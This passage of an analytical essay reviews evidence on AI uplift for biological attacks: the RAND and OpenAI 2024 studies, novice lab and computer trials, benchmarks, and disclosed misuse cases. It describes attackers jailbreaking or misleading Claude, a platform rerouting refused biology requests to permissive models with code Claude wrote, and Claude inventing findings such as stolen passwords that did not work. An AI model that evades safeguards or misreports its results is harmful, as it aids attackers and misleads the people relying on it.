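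RAND wrote in its abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This is careful wording, because it reports only that RAND measured no change. Elsewhere RAND goes further and says that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a still broader version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh thinks this may be overstated because the exercise tested only planning.

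### OpenAI's test of information gathering

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024; "LLM" stands for large language model) describes an experiment with 100 people, each working alone. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4.

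Each participant answered five written research questions, one for each broad stage in creating a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. The questions concerned different agents so that nobody would get complete instructions for any one of them. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

OpenAI measured five outcomes. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the practical details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also recorded how long each answer took and asked participants to rate how difficult the task was.

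| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version without the usual refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version with refusals | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. The gains in completeness are also hard to interpret because people who search the web often don't write down everything they find, whereas a chatbot produces long answers that participants can use as they are. Innovation scores were low in every group.

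Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. This is some evidence against the argument that models matter because they make dangerous information easier to use, at least for GPT-4 in sessions of this length. It does not address Gopal and colleagues' worry about whether people would try such tasks in the first place, because every participant had agreed in advance to attempt them.

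The two experiments were not entirely independent, because both relied on Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 people in RAND's teams and two of RAND's eight judges. It also designed OpenAI's tasks and scoring rules and provided expert grading. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, note that Gryphon took part in most of the early studies, including a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 that reported a "minor uplift" but gave few details of its methods. If the firm overlooked something that makes a plan dangerous, the omission could have affected all the studies it worked on.

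### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI used t-tests, which check whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would readily produce. It ran a separate test for each outcome, task and group. Running many tests makes it likely that at least one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups give 50 combinations, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%. No difference was significant after the correction. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It did not specify which group it meant, though the experts' gain was much larger.

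Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, used that footnote to criticize the study in February 2024. He argued that the correction suits a researcher who tries many unrelated comparisons without a particular hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, the company had therefore made a real result look like chance, probably by accident. He also noted that a study can fail to detect an effect but can't prove that it is absent, and that a study with groups of 25 is likely to miss a real effect.

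Marcus is persuasive on the main point. If the question is whether GPT-4 improved accuracy overall, tests of innovation or task time are irrelevant to the significance threshold. But accuracy was one of five outcomes, and unless researchers commit to a main outcome before they see the data, they or their critics may choose whichever came out best. Marcus proposed a larger experiment on experts with a single test registered in advance, which would resolve both problems.

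Two of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. OpenAI counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, and among the experts this number was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, and a few unusually able people in one group could raise its count on every task. He also stressed a fourfold difference on one task, where four of the 25 experts with the model reached that score and only one of the 25 without it did. With so few successes, random assignment alone would put at least four of the five in the model group about 17% of the time. He also picked the most striking of several tasks, a practice that corrections for multiple tests exist to discourage.

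OpenAI had already conceded part of this argument in its report. It describes the experiment as a possible "tripwire", a test meant to give early warning of danger, and notes that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, although for a tripwire a missed danger may do far more harm. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI interprets them as an indication that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. In the summary, it says that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", which is too small to be conclusive.

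One forum summary was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, and its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. The title fits the experts' result poorly, because that result is weak evidence of a modest gain in finding information. Whether the gain counts as significant depends on which question the test is meant to answer.

### A refusal can look like a lack of ability

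The models in the two experiments also had different restrictions. RAND's teams used models with safeguards. Members of the LLM A teams complained that the model refused many detailed questions and was hard to jailbreak, and the logs show that they fell back on ordinary searches. Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why those teams scored about the same as the teams without a model.

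A person who gets no answer from a model does no better than a person without one, even if the model could have helped. In the earlier formula's terms, RAND measured something closer to b × (p_m − p_s) than to p_m − p_s, where b is the chance of getting past the safeguards and p_m − p_s is the uplift from the model's full help. The measured difference could be small because the model had little help to offer or because the safeguards blocked that help. To use invented numbers, if a model's full help would raise a plan's score by 2 points but refusals let through only a quarter of that help, the average gain would be half a point, which an experiment the size of RAND's would usually miss.

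This limits how far RAND's result supports the objection that jailbreaks are harmless. The objection is about what happens after someone gets past the refusals, and an experiment in which the refusals partly held can't show that defeating them would have made no difference. The result may be more useful as evidence of how risky a model is as its developer offers it, but that risk can change as soon as somebody publishes a better jailbreak or steals the model's parameters.

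Refusals do not seem to be the whole explanation. LLM B was more willing to discuss an attack, and one team said it could easily get around the safeguards. Yet the LLM B teams scored lower on average than the LLM A teams. Some found its answers inconsistent and spent time checking them. Mouton and colleagues also reviewed the chat logs and found no output that gave a team critical information or a meaningful benefit over the internet. This is evidence about the models' ability, but only on the questions they answered. Mouton and colleagues state that they did not test models without any safeguards.

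The results for OpenAI's experts come closer to measuring hazard alone, because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, which in effect set b near 1. By one automated count, refusals or technical errors appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also observed that students using the standard model spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards.

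The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but the study can't show whether their expertise was the reason. They knew more biology, and they also used a research version of the model that didn't refuse, while the students used the standard version. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to give some students the research version or some experts the standard one. It withheld the research version from students for understandable security reasons, so the study didn't measure how much an unrestricted GPT-4 could help relative beginners, the group people have in mind when they worry about models spreading dangerous skills.

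Even the expert result probably understates the hazard from GPT-4. OpenAI had disabled the model's web browsing and data-analysis tools, participants worked alone for a few hours, and some who had access to the model never used it. A determined group would not have these limits.

### What the null results can exclude

RAND's exercise involved 45 people, but the main comparison was between four teams and eight. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. For LLM A, one of the two models tested, the interval is much wider, from about 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better. The models, with their safeguards, are therefore unlikely to have lifted the typical plan from untenable to satisfactory. They could still have improved plans moderately, and LLM A perhaps by a large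 amount.

Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point with their sample, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. But with results this scattered, a true effect of 1.0 point would have been statistically significant only about half the time.

OpenAI's samples have a similar weakness. With 25 people in each condition, an effect must be about 0.7 standard deviations or larger for one uncorrected test to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. For the same chance of detection at a threshold corrected for 50 tests, the effect would have to exceed 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledges that its study could detect only very large effects.

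Averages may also be the wrong measure, because a single capable group could cause a catastrophe. How much a model helps the best-placed attackers may matter more than how much it helps the typical one. RAND's scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, and a dozen teams are too few to show much about the top end of that range. No one knows how to convert points on either scale into a chance of success. The formula's p_m and p_s are probabilities of carrying out an attack, while these experiments measured experts' opinions of a document. OpenAI says it is unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

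Mouton and colleagues offer three explanations for their null result. Their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented anyone from producing a workable plan, or planning a biological attack may simply be very hard. They point out that the first two could have produced the same result even if the models were dangerous, and they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

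Both experiments involved only written work. Nobody grew, handled or produced any biological material, and no participant had to recover from a failed procedure. Peppin and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, stress that information is only an early step towards an attack. In late 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not show a meaningful increase in risk from then-current language models, and they knew of no experiment that had linked a model's information to the later steps.

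In the internet-only part of its study, OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected. Since bioterrorism remains rare, they inferred that laboratory access and expertise are probably the harder obstacles. This supports 1a3orn's blocker principle and weakens any claim that a chatbot is dangerous merely because it repeats published facts. But it also means that both experiments tested models where an attacker needed help least. If practical skill is what stops people, the important question is whether a model can teach it or correct mistakes as they happen. Neither experiment tested this, though later trials have.

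RAND tested models from summer 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so neither null result is evidence that a frontier model in 2026 adds little danger. Mouton and colleagues warned at the time that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful and could not say whether the next generation would close the gap. Nearly two years later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about newer systems in another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions, as a barrier, and may have created a false sense of security.

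## What trials and tests have found since 2024

The 2024 experiments involved only written work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models could help 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The few earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

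### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The participants had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Both groups could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

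Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

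People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These ran without safety classifiers, so safeguards were less likely to hide the models' abilities than in RAND's 2024 exercise.

The main outcome Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which gave no sign that the models helped (p = 0.759). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059).

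Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success at growing cells was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because it is one of several comparisons and leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment.

The models' advantage was more consistent in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because the same people took the steps in order and anyone who started well would count again at each later step. In a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest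 that novices who get further might finish given more time, but eight weeks was too short to test this.

### What nine completions can exclude

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the three central tasks. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. Because so few finished, the 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That group's rate was 6.6%, so the rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

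Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling.

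After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed a further analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimate that a novice with models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly hindered people, had no effect or more than doubled their chance of success. The estimated probability of at least some benefit is about 86%.

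Public danger does not rise in proportion to laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the view that laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

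The trial also left out some of those obstacles. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, so completing them doesn't show that someone could run a whole project. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, which made the work harder than it would be for a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

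### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give a very different impression in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month. They tested novices on work that requires only a computer ("in silico"). Anthropic had earlier run controlled trials in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift for novices, but that earlier studies of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants, and tested one model at a time.

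Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding and design problems. Most did one task, either with models or without. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, standard sets of questions or problems for comparing AI models, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

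Overall, access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two success rates is about 3.5, which is a fairer comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.42. Results varied greatly between tests, as these average scores show.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
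|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Experts scored higher on the fourth, a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

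Long-Form Virology is the one benchmark where models gave no advantage. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right source, leaving participants only to read it. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding and selecting information, and help less when someone else has already done this. But the result is weak evidence either way, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the test's instructions and models sometimes refused to help with it.

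The study has other weaknesses. The written results depend heavily on ten people, some participants had experience in testing AI models, and everyone knew whether they were using a model. The researchers could track AI use only on their own platform, though cheating by the internet-only group would have made the models' advantage look smaller. These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one in the virology test. For written questions, the 2024 finding of no significant benefit no longer holds.

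### Safeguards that few people noticed

Zhang and colleagues used publicly available models and report that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote and counts those who did not mention a problem, so it is not a rate of successful jailbreaks. Benchmark questions are also academic, and many may never have triggered a safeguard. Participants may therefore have got most of their help without bypassing anything, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that attackers can do by asking ordinary-looking questions. If so, the finding is weak evidence of how well safeguards work against someone who openly asks for a weapon.

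Safeguards intervened more often in another study. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether seven models could operate specialist biology software, a skill that might let non-experts use tools built for experts. The models could perform many of the first steps, though not reliably. Closed models often refused or were blocked by a separate filter, especially when a task involved viruses. The contrast between the two studies shows that how often people encounter safeguards depends on what they ask, but not that safeguards have improved, because the studies used different models and tasks.

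### What an expert-level score means

The much-repeated claim that AI outperforms virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover practical problems that arise in virology laboratories, and some include images. A typical question lists several statements, and the person or model must identify every correct one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. In a later test, SecureBio found that a pre-release model outperformed all the experts.

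These scores are evidence against the claim that a model only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. With web access, novices scored about 5% on this test and experts about 22%, so people using ordinary searches within the time allowed did not match the models. The objection's third premise, that studies have found little or no excess over the baseline, is therefore false for this kind of question.

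A model can beat most experts on a test where experts score 22% and still make many mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, scored 56% in 2026. The test also doesn't measure the ability to correct a mistake by running another experiment, as a virologist can after a bad result. A model's score also doesn't show how much a novice can get out of it. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models averaged 25.3% and often didn't copy a better answer when they could have.

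### From a correct answer to a working experiment

Participants in both 2026 studies could use models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain why the uplift was so much larger at a computer than in the laboratory. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the laboratory trial's interval extends to 2.62. The rest probably comes from differences in what the two kinds of work require.

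Benchmark questions only require an answer, while laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach such skills better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

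Novices may also lack the knowledge to ask a good question or spot a bad answer. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner in a laboratory has to recognise those details unaided. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret pictures.

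Another explanation consistent with Hong and colleagues' data is that the models' advice was often wrong. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND reanalyse participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They focus on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that needed only a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

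Many of the 56, however, had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that just 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. Still, some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a wrong choice of materials or method, which a better model could prevent. The researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They leave future trials to test whether novices would complete more work as a result.

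The reason novices fail affects how long the practical barrier will last. Better chatbots may change little if the problem is that text cannot teach manual skills, but uplift should grow as advice improves if bad advice is partly to blame. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate the problem of teaching manual skills through text by treating very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures.

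The trial partly supports them. More than half of the 76 novices with only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only five of the 76 completed the full sequence, so learning individual techniques was not enough. Jia and colleagues' timescales also rest largely on their own laboratory experience. SecureBio, which built the virology test, also had staff on the in silico study, so several of the arguments that AI uplift is large or growing come from one organisation.

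Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, has 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built around published charts may miss the ambiguity of routine work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an expert could get more from them than a novice. However, the grading is based on what the laboratory actually decided, and other decisions may have been reasonable.

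### Trained scientists and the models of 2026

Almost all of the results so far concern novices. A trained scientist starts with a better chance of success, so a smaller relative gain can add more danger per attempt. In an invented example, a model that raises a scientist's chance from 10% to 15% adds five successes per 100 attempts, while one that triples a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 0.2. But there are far more novices, and a model might encourage some of them to try. Results for one group therefore don't settle how much hazard a model adds through the other.

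Some developers, including Anthropic, already assess separately whether a model can help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and whether it can replace rare expert talent. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the model capable of the first but not the second.

Trials with 2026 models have mostly involved scientists and written work. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without the usual refusals. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

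Trained participants using Mythos Preview without refusals wrote significantly better protocols than those using only the internet. But their protocols still contained 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, and none was complete. A protocol with two fatal mistakes still fails, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher chance of success unless the scientist would notice and fix the remaining mistakes while working.

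The groups were also small. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 in a previous trial with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may not have been worse, because the earlier participants had four days to use their 16 hours and the later ones had three. But if such differences can reverse the order of two models, the exact size of any improvement is uncertain. Anthropic also stresses the large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, and says it is supporting longer studies of practical skill.

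Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, describes a two-day planning exercise on a plant disease problem whose solution would be beneficial. Teams of generalist biologists outperformed teams that included specialists in the subject. Expert graders estimated that the two-person teams had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of output. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model could let generalists replace top specialists on at least some tasks.

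The same report lists serious weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Users needed expertise to separate its promising suggestions from speculation. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it does not know whether they would work. Scientists' experience also suggests caution about practical benefits. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

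## The record of real misuse and what it can show

Trials and benchmarks measure what people could do with a model, whereas the objection's fourth premise is that actual misuse has so far been mild. That was a fair summary of the public record in 2024. By September 2026 it was wrong about hacking. In biology, a single company had by then disclosed five cases, all of uncertain purpose.

### From incremental help to large-scale theft

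In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for routine work such as translating documents, finding errors in code and drafting fraudulent emails. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited, incremental help beyond what public tools without AI already offered. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in October, after disrupting more than 20 hacking and influence operations since the start of the year.

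Eighteen months after the first of those reports, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations' networks, steal data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, though Anthropic doesn't report how much anyone paid. While the groups of 2024 had mostly asked a chatbot for help with their own work, this criminal used the model to carry out much of the attack and then analyse stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

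Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the next major case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

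Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people responsible used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos-class models appear in only one case, which involved extracting a model's abilities to train a rival. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They therefore show what can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

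| Attackers | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data from thousands of organisations through one software supplier |
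| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations worldwide | Student data from an education company; citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14; a dark-web service for looking up people linked to a political movement |
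| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model |

The fourth premise fails for hacking, unless "mild" means anything short of mass casualties. Someone whose political opinions or identity number has been published can't make them private again.

It is harder to establish how much of the damage was due to AI. Anthropic judges uplift by how much faster, more widely and more deeply an attacker could work, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without a model. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and in several of the most serious a person directed every step. The attackers mainly used the models for labour. Anthropic's investigators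 believe that individuals and small crews ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If they are right, AI has so far increased the number of attacks more than the damage from each one (a larger N rather than a larger S in the earlier formula). That is plausible, given that one activist got into 14 organisations, but the estimate comes from the company whose product the attackers used.

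The safeguards did not prevent these campaigns, but they had some effect. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work before it would take part, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Other misuse needed no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the harmful part of a project is often something the model cannot see.

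Outside hacking and fraud, people who misused Claude often achieved little. Anthropic found that most of the content from the nine influence operations it describes drew little or no genuine attention. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have responded. The operations that reached many people reached them through state broadcasters that already had an audience. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, although the safeguards blocked many of its requests. The group's test launch apparently failed, and it returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

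These differences resemble the gap between the computer-based and laboratory trials. Hacking happens entirely on computers, where a model can do the work and check at once whether it succeeded. Propagandists still have to find readers, and rocket builders have to get a rocket to fly. Biological work, like rocketry, has to succeed in the physical world, so the damage from hacking is weak evidence that similar damage from biology is close.

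### Five biological cases

Anthropic was, to its knowledge, the first private company to publicly share evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons, which it did in September 2026. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in each case Anthropic suspected deliberate concealment, a link to the government or military of a country it bars from using Claude, or both.

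| Subject | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Help with a grant application for research that would enhance the virus, at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu | Weeks of help with planning, analysis and writing for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to two of the company's weakest models |
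| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A full grant application on how the viruses evade the immune system | Allowed it; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers among the stated aims | Mostly allowed it |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme, and progress reports that kept their identity vague | Mostly allowed it |

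The word "blocked" in the title of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) fits the first case much better than the last three, in which the work continued until Anthropic closed the accounts. The stated reason for the bans in the two toxin cases was that the users had evaded regional restrictions. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and had deliberately allowed research on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. It concludes that a filter can't reliably infer a specialist's intentions, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

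The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developers had built in a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers had presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The research also progressed, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents.

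Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which other model received the refused requests or whether it answered them. The refusal's effect depends on that model's abilities, which is the baseline question again. The case also shows how one company's records can mislead, since Anthropic's logs contain a blocked request and no harm, while any useful answer would be in another company's logs.

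### Weapons programme or ordinary science?

Specialists disagree about what the five cases mean. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from the published information "what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens involved already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so he does not find studying them suspicious in itself. A military institute may also study them for defensive reasons. The United States military, for example, funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who paid them, what else their institution did, and whether other evidence pointed to an active weapons programme in that country.

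Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's findings before their release and drew a much darker conclusion. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes him as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to develop dangerous pathogens.

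Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic established. The company writes that it is not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. Weber may have drawn on knowledge that isn't public, but the reason he gives in the article is that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that these five users worked for a weapons programme.

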